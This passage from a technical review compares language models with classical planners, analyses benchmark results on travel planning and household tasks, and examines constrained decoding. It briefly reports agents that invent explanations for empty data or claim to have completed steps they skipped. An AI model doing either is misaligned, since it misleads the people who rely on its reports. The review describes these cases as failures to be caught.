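| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 27 | 34 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 205 | 231 | 152 |

Gemini solves slightly more tasks than the planner overall, but the gap between them varies widely by type of task. Gemini is much better at the sandwich and spanner tasks, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions many times. The planner is much better at running a lift and exploring a planet, and somewhat better at pushing boxes. Because they fail on different tasks, a system that ran both and kept any plan that passed VAL would solve at least 279 of the 360 tasks. Its lead over Gemini would be larger than Gemini's lead over the planner.

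With scrambled names, Gemini solved 14 fewer tasks and GPT-5 solved 53 fewer. The older GPT-4.1 went from 20 solved tasks to none. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised famous puzzles without their names, for example by identifying Sokoban from the grid and the pushing. But it never recognised Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner, and it solved only seven fewer tasks across those four domains, so familiarity with the puzzles can't explain the small drop there.

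Many of the plans were also far longer than we would expect from the compounding argument. Several had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote a valid one with 1,729 steps for the lift. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, a plan of that length would be valid about 18% of the time. This was the longest of many attempts, so we can't infer GPT-5's usual error rate from it, but it rules out the idea that models lose track after a few dozen steps.

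The language models need far more computing power than the planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek R1, the one model in the study whose size is public, needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics processor memory to run, and it solved only 157 tasks. Corrêa and colleagues say the models use orders of magnitude more energy and time.

A second comparison is even more favourable to the models, but weaker as evidence. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and two classical planners 48 problems in Blocksworld and 48 in Grippers, where a robot carries objects between rooms. GPT-5.2 solved all 96, in about 102 seconds each. The planner OPTIC solved 46% of the Blocksworld problems and 65% of the Grippers problems, and Fast Downward solved 27% and 15%. Fan and colleagues deliberately chose problems that were hard for planners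 and stopped each run after five minutes. Fast Downward is also a toolkit with many search methods, and they don't report which they used. The result shows that GPT-5.2 can solve problems that a planner fails to solve, but not that it is the better planner in general.

### Legal, finished and much too long

In the planning tests, any valid plan counted as a success. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, also measured how good the plans were. Their puzzle is a four-by-four board of numbered tiles with one empty cell, and each move slides a neighbouring tile into that cell. Some boards had up to three blocked cells. The prompt gave the starting position and the goal, and the model had to write a shortest sequence of moves in one response without tools.

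Finding the length of a shortest solution can take a lot of computing, so Cheng and Ling chose boards for which it is easy to prove. Each move shifts one tile by one cell, so it reduces the sum of the tiles' distances from their places by at most one. A solution therefore needs at least as many moves as that sum. Cheng and Ling kept only boards with a known solution of exactly that length. Each model made three attempts at 320 boards whose shortest solutions had 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves.

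| Model | Every move legal | Reached the goal | Shortest possible | Extra moves when it reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 83.5% | 0% | 28.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.2% | 84.2% | 0% | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.2% | 60.0% | 0% | 19.1 |
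| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.6% | 56.0% | 0.8% | 19.8 |

The three strongest models solved the puzzles in all 960 attempts. They also solved every board in a harder set, where each needed 50 or 60 moves. Over both sets, Astra wrote about 62,000 moves, none of them illegal. At an error rate of one in 10,000, it would have made about six illegal moves on average.

The plans were often wasteful, though, and more so as the puzzles grew. Efficiency here is the length of the shortest solution divided by the length of the model's solution. Astra's fell from 0.82 on 30-move puzzles to 0.63 on 40-move ones, so it took roughly 63 moves to solve a 40-move puzzle. In the harder set, Astra used 71 extra moves on average and Opus 5.5 used 99.

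A shortest plan should have been easiest to find on boards like these. Because of how Cheng and Ling selected them, every move in a shortest solution brings a tile closer to its place, so a search program can ignore all other moves. Extra moves do no harm in a puzzle, but they may matter as much as an occasional failure for a robot that uses energy or an agent that pays for each action.

### What smaller models still lack

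The weaker models in the table rarely broke a rule. Of Luna's 384 failures, 46 contained an illegal move and 338 were legal plans that didn't end at the goal, so a list of allowed moves wouldn't help Luna much. It needs a search that looks ahead, like the one used by the robot that put the cold apple on the table. The problem gets worse as puzzles get longer. On 40-move puzzles, only 42% of Luna's legal plans and 32% of Haiku's reached the goal.

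*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The study tested them on 1,040 questions of eight types. Some concern a single step, such as which actions are possible now and what an action would change. Others concern the whole problem, such as whether a state can ever be reached, or which facts must become true at some point in every plan. A statistical analysis of the answers suggested two separate abilities, and a model weak in one could not make up for it with the other.

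Larger models and written reasoning improved judgements of single steps but helped little with questions about the whole problem. Letting the models keep files of visited states and dead ends, as a search program would, did not raise overall accuracy for seven of the eight models that could use the files. These results fairly directly support giving smaller models the local judgements and leaving the global constraints to a program. Huang and colleagues did not test frontier models, which clearly do find long plans, so the results should not be extended to them.

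Training can make a model much more reliable on a narrow range of problems. Fan and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that solved at most 2% of their small planning problems with safety rules. They trained it first on correct plans and then on its own attempts. In the second stage, VAL checked each attempt, and the reward depended on the type of error, with a larger penalty for breaking a safety rule than for missing a goal. Afterwards the model solved between 88% and 100% of new problems, depending on the domain. GPT-5 Nano, which had no such training, solved 18% in Blocksworld and 94% in Grippers.

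Here the formal rules were applied during training instead of while the system was running. This saves work later, but the model has only learned to follow the rules, and nothing enforces them when it runs. On Blocksworld problems with at most six blocks, 12% of the trained model's plans still contained an action whose precondition was not met.

### What remains of "models cannot plan"

Some language models can find long, valid plans by themselves. The best ones can do so even without familiar words to guide them, although names still help. The argument that symbolic structure is needed because models can't do these things is based on the models of 2024.

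A perfect record over 960 attempts still doesn't guarantee correctness. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, such a record would occur about 6% of the time, and a company that generates 100,000 plans a month would get 300 bad ones. The record also covers only one kind of puzzle, whereas a proof of soundness covers every problem expressible in the planner's notation. More testing can lower the estimate of the failure rate but can never bring it to zero.

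Classical planners are also still better at finding optimal plans, and they are cheaper to run. Corrêa and colleagues did not ask for shortest plans, but they say that planners have a decisive advantage there, which fits the wasteful solutions to the sliding puzzles. A frontier model is a poor choice for a problem that a planner can solve in seconds on one processor core, at least if a formal description already exists.

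That condition held in all of the planning tests, because the researchers needed exact rules to score the answers and so gave the models complete, unambiguous problems. On such problems, adding a verifier takes almost no extra work, and a model's ability to make sense of vague instructions helps very little. In travel planning, by contrast, somebody first has to work out the constraints from an ordinary request. The tests show that a frontier model can do the planner's part, but not how well it follows rules that it has to find in the request itself.

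## Does enforcing rules work better than stating them?

In the planning tests, researchers gave the models every rule in exact form. Ordinary requests leave many rules unstated, so a system with rules in its code has an advantage: its programmers have already worked out what the rules are. Such a system could beat an ordinary agent for any of three reasons. Its code may contain rules that the agent has to infer. It may be unable to break rules that the agent has but doesn't always follow. Or it may search better, by trying more plans or abandoning bad ones sooner.

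Enforcement deserves credit only for the violations it prevents beyond those prevented by stating the rules. To measure this, researchers have to compare two systems that are given the same rules and search in the same way, and enforce the rules in only one.

### Travel requests with unstated rules

The best-known comparison uses a travel benchmark. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, collected 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. An agent looks up flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions in a closed database of about four million entries and writes a plan for every day. A program then checks the plan against two groups of rules:

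- The request itself can set a budget, a room type, house rules such as permission to smoke, a cuisine and a means of transport.
- Eight rules of common sense apply to every trip, but the benchmark doesn't tell the agent about them. For example, the traveller shouldn't eat at the same restaurant twice, combine a flight with driving their own car, or book one night at a hotel with a two-night minimum.

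Every request has a solution, because graduate students wrote a valid plan for each one. Xie and colleagues then reset the budgets to match the cost of those plans, in case the original budgets were too generous. In early 2024, GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 0.6% of the requests.

The benchmark reports two kinds of score for each group of rules:

micro pass rate = (rules kept, over all plans) / (rules that apply, over all plans)

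macro pass rate = (plans that keep every rule) / (all plans)

The macro rate is usually much lower, because a plan fails if it breaks even one rule. If a system follows each of the eight commonsense rules 92.71% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, only about 0.9271⁸ = 55% of its plans follow all eight. The final pass rate is the share of plans that follow every commonsense rule and also meet every request.

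### The workflow's headline results

Qiu and colleagues tested their design, the Source Code Agent, on this benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. Their program fixes the order of the steps and keeps track of the current city, the remaining budget and the restaurants already used. When the traveller needs dinner, the program removes the used restaurants from the list and has the model choose among the rest. The program also checks a hotel's minimum stay before booking and raises an error if the trip doesn't end in the city where it began.

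Qiu and colleagues report that 35.56% of the workflow's plans passed, compared with 18.00% for the best rival, *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). *ATLAS* divides the work among several language-model agents. One looks up information, one lists the rules it can find, one writes the plan and one checks it. ReAct, a simpler agent that alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, passed 10.40%. The Source Code Agent averaged 10.2 steps, compared with 14.0 for ReAct.

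Qiu and colleagues count 11 violations of commonsense rules for their system, against 275 for ATLAS and 835 for ReAct. But their system violates more explicit requests than ATLAS does, 336 against 265. They explain that their workflow concentrates on the unstated commonsense rules, and expect that adding checks for explicit requests would close the gap.

### Figures that don't fit together

The count of 11 violations can't be right. By Qiu and colleagues' macro rate, 45.56% of the plans broke at least one commonsense rule, so 1,000 plans contain at least 456 violations, and their micro rate implies 583.

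The number of tasks is also doubtful. Qiu and colleagues say that they used the benchmark's 1,000 test requests, but 35.56% of 1,000 isn't a whole number of plans, and neither are the macro rates of 54.44% for common sense and 38.89% for explicit requests. Averaging over three runs doesn't explain the fractions. The three rates do match 64, 98 and 70 plans out of 180, the size of the benchmark's smaller validation set. The micro rates also fit that set.

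The rivals' figures, however, are identical to those that Choi and colleagues published for the 1,000 test requests. Qiu and colleagues therefore seem to have compared their own result on 180 requests with their rivals' results on 1,000 different ones.

Choi and colleagues also published results for the same model on the 180 validation requests, which allows a fairer comparison. The last two rows of the table follow from the micro rates.

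| On 180 validation requests | ReAct | ATLAS | Source Code Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that pass everything | 11.67% | 23.33% | 35.56% |
| Plans that keep all commonsense rules | 22.78% | 37.78% | 54.44% |
| Plans that meet all explicit requests | 38.89% | 38.89% | 38.89% |
| Commonsense violations | 297 | 239 | 105 |
| Unmet explicit requests | 184 | 183 | 211 |

The workflow's lead over ATLAS shrinks from 17.6 to 12.2 percentage points, with the workflow producing 64 valid plans and ATLAS 42. If the systems were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 1% of the time, so the lead is probably real. It may still slightly overstate the workflow's advantage, since developers often tune their systems on the validation set.

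The advantage comes entirely from the unstated rules. All three systems met every explicit request in the same share of plans, and the Source Code Agent missed the most individual requests. Of its 116 failed plans, 110 missed at least one request. The budget may be part of the reason, because it is harder to enforce than a ban on repeated restaurants. A program can remove used restaurants from the options at each meal, but a running total isn't enough to determine whether the remaining money will cover the last night.

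With a stronger model, ATLAS may even do better than the workflow. Qiu and colleagues report that 40.00% of their workflow's plans passed with Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 35.00% for ATLAS. But the ATLAS figure again comes from the 1,000 test requests, and ATLAS reached 44.44% on the validation set. A score of 40.00% works out to a whole number of plans on either set, so we can't tell which ATLAS figure to compare it with.

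Qiu and colleagues also argue that their workflow's advantage over ATLAS grows with trip length. On three-day trips, the workflow passed 52.1% and ATLAS 22.3%; on seven-day trips, they passed 24.6% and 7.8%. The ratio between the two pass rates grows, but the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 17. These numbers are also questionable, because ATLAS's results for the three trip lengths average 13.8% rather than 18.00%.

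### Telling the rivals the rules

The workflow's programmers could read the eight unstated rules in the benchmark's description, while ATLAS and ReAct had to guess them. To address this, Qiu and colleagues ran a second test in which they began the other systems' prompts with all thirteen kinds of rule, eight of common sense and five of explicit request. On 100 requests, the Source Code Agent scored 37.20, ATLAS 24.50 and ReAct 17.00. CodeAct, an agent that acts by writing Python code, scored 19.00. They conclude that most of the gap remains when every system knows the rules, and so comes from enforcement.

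This would be the right experiment if the scores made sense. Qiu and colleagues define the score for each request as

score = (share of commonsense rules kept + share of explicit requests met) / 2

By this formula, ReAct's published rates give a score of about (75 + 49) / 2 = 62 without the rules in its prompt. A score of 17 with the rules would mean that adding them made ReAct much worse, but Qiu and colleagues say it improved. The workflow should score about 71, not 37.

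The reported scores look more like final pass rates, but a pass rate on 100 requests in a single run has to be a whole number, and 24.50 and 37.20 aren't. The statistical test also compares yes-or-no outcomes, not scores on a scale. The result may well point in the right direction, but nobody can tell how large the effect was without knowing what the score measures.

The claim that the workflow enforced the rules is also doubtful. Qiu and colleagues say it contained all thirteen, and it delivered a plan for every request, but 64% of those plans failed. If it had rejected every violation, they would all have passed. At best, then, the test compares rival methods that were given all the rules with a workflow that enforces only some of them and also follows a better procedure.

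There is better evidence that knowing the rules helps. Qiu and colleagues report that adding hints to ATLAS's prompts reduced repeated restaurants from 20 cases to 2, but conflicting means of transport only from 65 to 38. So a hint can nearly eliminate violations of one rule and be much less effective for another. When Choi and colleagues ran ATLAS with Gemini 2.5 Pro but without the agent that lists the rules, the share of plans that met all explicit requests fell by 14.4 percentage points, although the requests were still in the prompt.

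Checking plans and looking up more information also made a large difference. Without any checking, ATLAS's pass rate with Gemini was 20.6%. One round of criticism by the checking agent raised it to 29.4%, and three rounds to 31.1%. Further rounds added little because the information needed for a valid plan was often missing. When Choi and colleagues let the system go back and look up more options, the rate rose to 44.4%. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) reports a similar benefit from revision, with pass rates rising from 25% to 35% in one comparison and from 20% to 45% in another.

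In a test with live web searches, Choi and colleagues told each system which rules its plan had broken and let it try again. After three rounds, ATLAS passed 84%, ReAct 59%, and a single agent that did everything 27%. The planners in ATLAS and ReAct were free to break the rules throughout. A reliable critic can therefore provide much of what a fixed workflow does, as long as the system uses the criticism well.

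### Clear procedures and open-ended ones

Qiu and colleagues tested their design on two other benchmarks, again with Claude Sonnet 4. In ALFWorld, a simulated household with tasks such as heating food and putting it away, the workflow completed 130 of 134 tasks and ReAct completed 122. Reflexion, an agent that writes down lessons from its failures, completed 128 with up to three attempts at each task. The tasks follow a few fixed patterns, which suit a program well, but the ordinary agents already completed most of them, so there was little room for improvement.

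The second benchmark, ScienceWorld, consists of simple science experiments in a text-based world. The workflow solved 17 of 30 tasks and ReAct solved 13, a difference that could easily be chance. Some experiments, for example in plant growing and genetics, require discoveries that no fixed procedure can anticipate, and both systems failed on them. The workflow took 16.6 steps on average, compared with 22.3 for ReAct.

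Even these results are hard to interpret. Qiu and colleagues also report an average of 70.4% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, although the single run scored only 56.7%. If the single run had been one of the three, the standard deviation would have been at least 12 points. They don't explain the difference. They conclude, modestly and sensibly, that a workflow helps to the extent that people already know the right procedure.

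Qiu and colleagues' reports from daily operation are more persuasive evidence for enforcement. One of their workflows investigates about 40 groups of incidents a week in which Java servers have run out of memory. Copying a server's memory pauses the server, so the program blocks the copy until the server has stopped receiving customers' requests. Before this check was added, about six incidents a quarter involved copying the memory of a server still in use, and afterwards none did.

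The other workflow handles crashes of an Android app. It stops if it can't find the crashed code, and it files a report only if it can name at least one recent change as a suspected cause. False reports fell from about 30% to 8%. When Qiu and colleagues removed a similar check from the server workflow in an experiment, the model received empty data and invented a memory leak to explain it. A rule such as "do not guess" might have prevented some of these inventions, but the check stops the workflow before the model can guess.

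Both workflows also shortened investigations, from an average of about 30 minutes to 5 for a server and from four hours to eight minutes for an app crash. However, these figures compare the workflows with engineers working by hand, not with an agent that has the same instructions in its prompt, so they provide little evidence about whether enforcing the procedure is faster than stating it.

Agents can also claim to have completed steps that they skipped. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a software security audit in which an agent with the whole procedure in its prompt missed a hidden flaw. A program inspected another agent's files after every stage, and that agent found the flaw. This is only one task, with one reported result per method.

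### The same prompt, with and without enforcement

Albinhassan and colleagues ran a much cleaner test with household robots. Their system splits each chore into two phases, finding things and planning what to do with them.

In the first phase, a model that can process images looks for the objects in the task. At each step it receives a camera image and a short list of options, such as going to the kitchen table, opening the fridge or taking a closer look. It reports what the image shows and picks an option. A program records a fact, such as that an apple is in the fridge, only if several viewpoints support it or the robot has confirmed it by interacting with the apple. When the program has enough facts, it writes them as a starting state.

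In the second phase, the model plans from this written state without seeing more images. Albinhassan and colleagues compared several ways of planning from the same starting state. The prompt always describes the actions and says that an action works only if its conditions already hold. In some versions, a program also removes every forbidden action while the model writes. The prompt is worded the same with or without this program, so any difference comes from enforcing the rules rather than from knowing them.

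The table shows the share of tasks completed with the largest model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters. VirtualHome is a second simulator with shorter chores.

| How the model plans | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the plan it finds most probable | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Reasons in writing first | 59.0% | 16.9% |
| Most probable plan, allowed actions only | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Search over all actions | 99.0% | 29.2% |
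| Search over allowed actions only | 99.0% | 95.5% |

Enforcing the rules raised success by 37.5 points in VirtualHome and by 17 points in ALFWorld. This is good evidence that enforcement can add a lot to rules that a model has already read. Written reasoning made almost no difference, even with room for 32,000 tokens. (The ALFWorld figures for all versions except the full system fit 130 tasks rather than the stated 134. Counting the other four as failures would lower them by about a point at most.)

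A stated rule and an error message together may also not be enough. Albinhassan and colleagues tested the same model as an ordinary agent, which chose one action at a time from camera images and was told when an action failed. It completed 26.9% of tasks in ALFWorld. After a failure, it immediately repeated the same request 18% of the time, and it got stuck in a loop in 42.5% of all tasks. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, repeated a failed request 72% of the time.

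### Why the list and the search need each other

In ALFWorld, adding the separate gains from the list and the search to the basic result would give about 46%, but together they reached 95.5% because they solve different problems. The list keeps the plan executable but can't stop the model from taking allowed steps that don't lead to the goal. The search can find a way to the goal, but without the list it spends time on plans the robot can't carry out.

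Let e be the chance that a proposed plan is executable, and g the chance that an executable plan reaches the goal. A single proposal succeeds with probability e·g. With N independent proposals, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − e·g)ᴺ

A list of allowed actions raises e to 1. The table gives the result for two invented tasks and ten proposals.

| | Short task: e = 0.6, g = 0.98 | Long task: e = 0.01, g = 0.3 |
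|---|---|---|
| One proposal | 59% | 0.3% |
| One proposal, allowed actions only | 98% | 30% |
| Ten proposals | over 99% | 3% |
| Ten proposals, allowed actions only | over 99% | 97% |

The short task reproduces the pattern in VirtualHome, where either the list or the search is enough. The long task resembles ALFWorld, where only the combination works. Real ALFWorld tasks vary in difficulty, so the model solves some of them without help, and a real search also learns from its failed attempts. But successful plans were longer in ALFWorld, where they had eight actions on average and up to 30, than in VirtualHome, where they had 6.4 on average and at most eight.

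The search without the list also uses formal structure. It uses the PDDL description to recognise a valid plan and standard planning heuristics to score the others, so it is a version of proposing and checking. The experiment therefore also compares checking plans afterwards with excluding bad steps as the model writes. Checking was just as successful on short chores but far less successful on long ones, as the calculation of how many tries checking needs would suggest.

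When the system searched, the list helped larger models less, though how much less depended on the task. Without a search, the list's benefit didn't change consistently with model size. The next table shows how many percentage points the list added for each model size.

| What the list added to | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most probable plan, VirtualHome | 18.0 | 40.5 | 37.5 |
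| The search, VirtualHome | 16.5 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| The most probable plan, ALFWorld | 21.6 | 21.5 | 16.9 |
| The search, ALFWorld | 85.5 | 75.5 | 66.3 |

In VirtualHome, the largest model proposes plans good enough for the search to succeed without the list. In ALFWorld, the list still added 66 points. A much better model might make it unnecessary there too, since frontier models have written thousands of puzzle moves without an illegal one. Albinhassan and colleagues didn't test such a model with these prompts, but they did test Gemini 3 Flash as an ordinary agent with camera images. It completed 91% of the chores in VirtualHome but only 51% in ALFWorld. Those figures reflect mistakes in seeing as well as in planning.

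### The missing planner

Neither the main results nor the appendices include a classical planner running without the language model. This is a serious omission, because after the first phase the system has everything such a planner needs: a starting state, a goal and a PDDL description of the actions. The search already uses heuristics from Fast Downward, and running Fast Downward on the same files would have been easy.

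These tasks are also small for a planner. If Fast Downward solved them all within seconds, the language model would add nothing to the second phase. The rise from 15.4% to 95.5% would then support using a planner, rather than having a language model choose among allowed actions. There is some reason to suspect this, because Yidou-Weng and colleagues' household system did well without its language model.

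The first phase would need a model in any case, because a planner cannot recognise a fork in a photograph. Deciding what is on the table is a local judgement, and the program sensibly checks it by requiring a second viewpoint. The study is fairly good evidence for separating seeing from planning, but it doesn't show whether a language model helps with the planning itself.

### Predicting what a person will do next

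A third study separates enforcement from the other two explanations even more strictly, although the network it restricts isn't a language model. In *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior*, Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts the second half of an activity from the first, so that a robot could offer help in time. They assembled 15,002 artificial episodes from recordings of people performing single actions, such as yawning or putting on a jacket. Each episode has one of eight overall goals, such as a morning routine or office work.

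Soleimani and colleagues trained a small neural network, with about two million parameters, to predict a goal and then the next actions. They used a formal hierarchy, which lists the actions that can belong to each goal, in two ways. During training, they penalised the network for unlikely sequences of actions and for drifting away from the goal that the first half of the sequence suggested. During prediction, they could also set the probability of every action outside the predicted goal to zero, which they call hard masking.

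| System | Predicted actions outside the goal | Right next action among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy without a neural network | 0% | 56.5% |
| Network without rules | 5.0% | 80.4% |
| Network trained with rules | 2.0% | 81.1% |
| The same network with hard masking | 0% | 81.5% |

The last two rows use the same network and differ only in the mask, so comparing them isolates the effect of enforcement. The mask removed all remaining violations without lowering accuracy. The 0.4-point rise in accuracy is within the normal variation between training runs, so it isn't evidence that the mask improved the predictions. The hierarchy alone was consistent but inaccurate, because it can exclude actions but is bad at deciding which of the remaining ones is most likely.

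Training with the rules had already removed 60% of the violations. This is the closest the study comes to testing a model that has learned the rules but isn't forced to follow them. Some violations remained, as they do when a rule is stated in a prompt.

The mask did so little harm because Soleimani and colleagues based it on a rule that always holds in their data: the true next action belongs to the true goal. So if the system predicts the goal correctly, as it did in 77.5% of episodes, the mask cannot remove the right answer. They used another rule only as a preference during training. Under this rule, one action should follow another only if the same pair occurs in the training data. About 6% of the consecutive pairs in the real test sequences break it, and about a quarter of the sequences contain at least one such pair, so a mask based on this rule would have excluded some correct answers.

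When the predicted goal is wrong, the mask can make the next prediction worse. In one episode, a person in the middle of a morning routine was about to put on a jacket. The masked system and a system without one both misclassified the routine as office work. The unmasked system still predicted that the person would get dressed, which broke the rule but fit the actual routine. The masked system could only predict office actions.

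Such mistakes don't show up in the count of violations. Soleimani and colleagues also tested the system on episodes that combined parts of the hierarchy in ways it had not seen in training. On these episodes, it predicted the right goal only 53.9% of the time, but the violation rate was still exactly zero.

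## Do hard limits on output damage the model's judgement?

Soleimani and colleagues' mask removes whole actions, but a mask for a language model has to work token by token. Researchers disagree about whether token-by-token masking makes models reason worse.

### How a mask works

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the usual procedure. A parser, which is a program that analyses text according to a grammar, reads what the model has written so far and returns every token that could come next in a valid answer. The program then blocks all other tokens and rescales the rest, as it would with actions. If p(x | h) is the probability of token x after the text h, and L(h) is the total probability of the allowed tokens, an allowed token ends up with

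q(x | h) = p(x | h) / L(h)

If the answer must be "Yes." or "No.", for example, the first token has to begin one of these, and after "Yes" only the full stop is allowed. Most developers want JSON, a format that stores data as named fields inside braces. A schema lists the fields and the type of each, such as text or a number.

Tokens don't always match the symbols of a grammar, since a single token can contain both a closing quotation mark and a comma. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) handles this by working out beforehand which sequences of symbols the model's tokens can produce. It also reports that other tools often crash or produce incorrect outputs, so the output is guaranteed to follow the grammar only if the software works correctly.

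### Why the odds come out wrong

Suppose a traveller can visit either the Museum of Glass or the beach. The Museum of Modern Art is closed, but the model hasn't been given this information and is most likely to suggest it. The model begins its answer with "Museum" with probability 0.9 and with "Beach" with probability 0.1. After "Museum", it names the Museum of Glass only 1% of the time and the closed museum otherwise. After "Beach", every continuation is valid.

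| Answer | Model without limits | Masking at each step | Model's odds among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum of Modern Art | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Museum of Glass | 0.9% | 90% | 8% |
| Beach | 10% | 10% | 92% |

The last column shows the probabilities we would get if we let the model answer freely and threw away every invalid answer. The Museum of Glass has a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the beach 0.1, so the museum's share is 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%. Masking gives it 90%. Both "Museum" and "Beach" can begin a valid answer, so the mask removes neither. It blocks the closed museum only after the model has written "Museum", when the model can no longer choose the beach.

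Masking can distort a model's output even if all strings would be equally likely without it. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), such a model writes strings of five digits, each 0 or 1. The grammar allows 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. Each allowed string should have a probability of 1/17, but with masking the model writes 00000 half the time.

### Getting the odds right

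Grammar-aligned decoding aims for the last column of the table. This takes the same kind of look-ahead that Yidou-Weng and colleagues use for plans. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) defines c(h) as the chance that the model, continuing freely from h, ends with a valid answer. The right probability for the next token x is then

p(x | h) · c(hx) / c(h)

In the example, c is 0.01 after "Museum", 1 after "Beach" and 0.109 at the start. The probability of "Museum" is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.109, or about 8%. Calculating c exactly is usually impractical, so researchers have looked for ways to avoid doing so.

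One method, ASAp, estimates c from the samples it draws. It starts by assuming that every beginning can end in a valid output, and lowers its estimate each time it finds an invalid continuation. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) points out that ASAp still distorts the odds, because it draws every sample with a mask. The alternative is to draw samples without a mask, reject the invalid ones, and avoid proposing them again, which keeps the odds exact. In the example, plain rejection takes 9.2 tries on average. If the program rules out the closed museum after the first rejection, the second try always succeeds, and the average falls to 1.9.

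*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) observes that these methods differ mainly in how far they go back after an error. Ordinary masking goes back one token, and ASAp goes back to the beginning. The paper's own method usually goes back to a recent point where the model was uncertain, which is faster than starting again and distorts the model's probabilities less than masking does.

A program can also keep the mask and correct the odds afterwards. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) weights each finished answer by the product of L over all its steps. Out of 100 masked answers to the traveller, about 90 name the Museum of Glass, each with a weight of 0.01, and 10 name the beach, each with a weight of 1. The museum's share of the total weight is 0.9 / 10.9, or 8% again. The full method applies the weights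 while the model is still writing, and replaces unpromising answers with copies of better ones. This method let small open models beat models more than eight times their size on tasks such as writing database queries. Part of that gain came from extra checks, such as running the unfinished code, rather than from correcting the odds.

Beam search is a simpler method that keeps several partial answers and compares their total probabilities. If it keeps two, it retains both "Museum" and "Beach", then finds that the Museum of Glass has a total probability of 0.009 and the beach 0.1. All these methods need extra computation for every answer. *GrammarRL* (2026) moves that work into training by rewarding a model for good answers within the grammar. This improved masked answers by an average of 9.8 points over three tasks, and on two of them it matched or beat beam search without the extra computation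 per answer.

### The dispute of 2024

The methods above restore the model's own preferences among valid answers. A separate complaint is that format rules make those preferences worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on three reasoning tasks: solving school mathematics problems, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects as people swap them. GPT-3.5 solved 76% of the mathematics problems in ordinary text, but 49% when the prompt gave it a JSON schema to follow. In classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses, JSON often helped.

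Some of the losses came from the order of the output fields. When GPT-3.5 used OpenAI's JSON mode on the letter task, it always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

The strongest criticism came from Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, a blog post by a company that sells software for constrained output. One of the prompts for JSON told the model that it "must use the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming any tool. The scoring was also shaky. For one set of recorded answers in ordinary text, accuracy was 35%, 57% or 61%, depending on how a program or a second model extracted the answers. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better with constrained output on all three reasoning tasks. (The object task had another problem: two versions of the prompt asked for one of "four" choices and then listed seven.)

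In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), the developer Dylan Castillo confirmed Kurt's results for Llama but not for GPT-4o-mini. With improved prompts and three examples, GPT-4o-mini scored 93% on the object task in ordinary text and 66% with a JSON schema. So the original study was badly flawed, but at least one of the losses it reported was real.

### Is it the prompt or the mask?

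A developer who wants JSON usually asks for it in the prompt and enforces it with a mask. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effects of the two by running the same prompts with and without the mask. They tested six open models on competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles, in four formats. The format had a significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations, and in 36 of those the effect was already there without the mask.

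Most of the accuracy loss came from asking for a format, which lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Enforcing the format with a mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points but raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 56% to 92%. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format.

GPT-5.4 nano, one of those three, was the one large exception. It did fine with enforced JSON but lost 59 points in mathematics with enforced XML, another data format. It filled the answer field with phrases about how to proceed instead of doing the calculation. An older OpenAI model did well with the same setup, so Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer one only for JSON.

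Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and prove that, under certain conditions, a mask can't do harm. Let y be the correct answer and L₁, …, Lₙ the shares of probability that the mask keeps at each step. If y is allowed, its probability with the mask is

q(y) = p(y) / (L₁ · L₂ · … · Lₙ)

No L is greater than 1, so q(y) is at least p(y). The same is true if the model always takes the most probable token, because the mask never removes a token in y.

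The proof is correct, but its guarantee is weaker than it seems, because it counts an invalid answer as wrong and so compares masking with a system that gets a single try. If the beach is the right choice for our traveller, the model has a 10% chance of choosing it with or without the mask. Letting the model try again after each invalid answer would raise that chance to 92%.

It also depends on the reasoning being the same in both cases, which isn't true if the mask is already active while the model reasons. In Lee and colleagues' XML grammar, for instance, the reasoning couldn't contain < or >, so a model couldn't write an inequality in the usual way.

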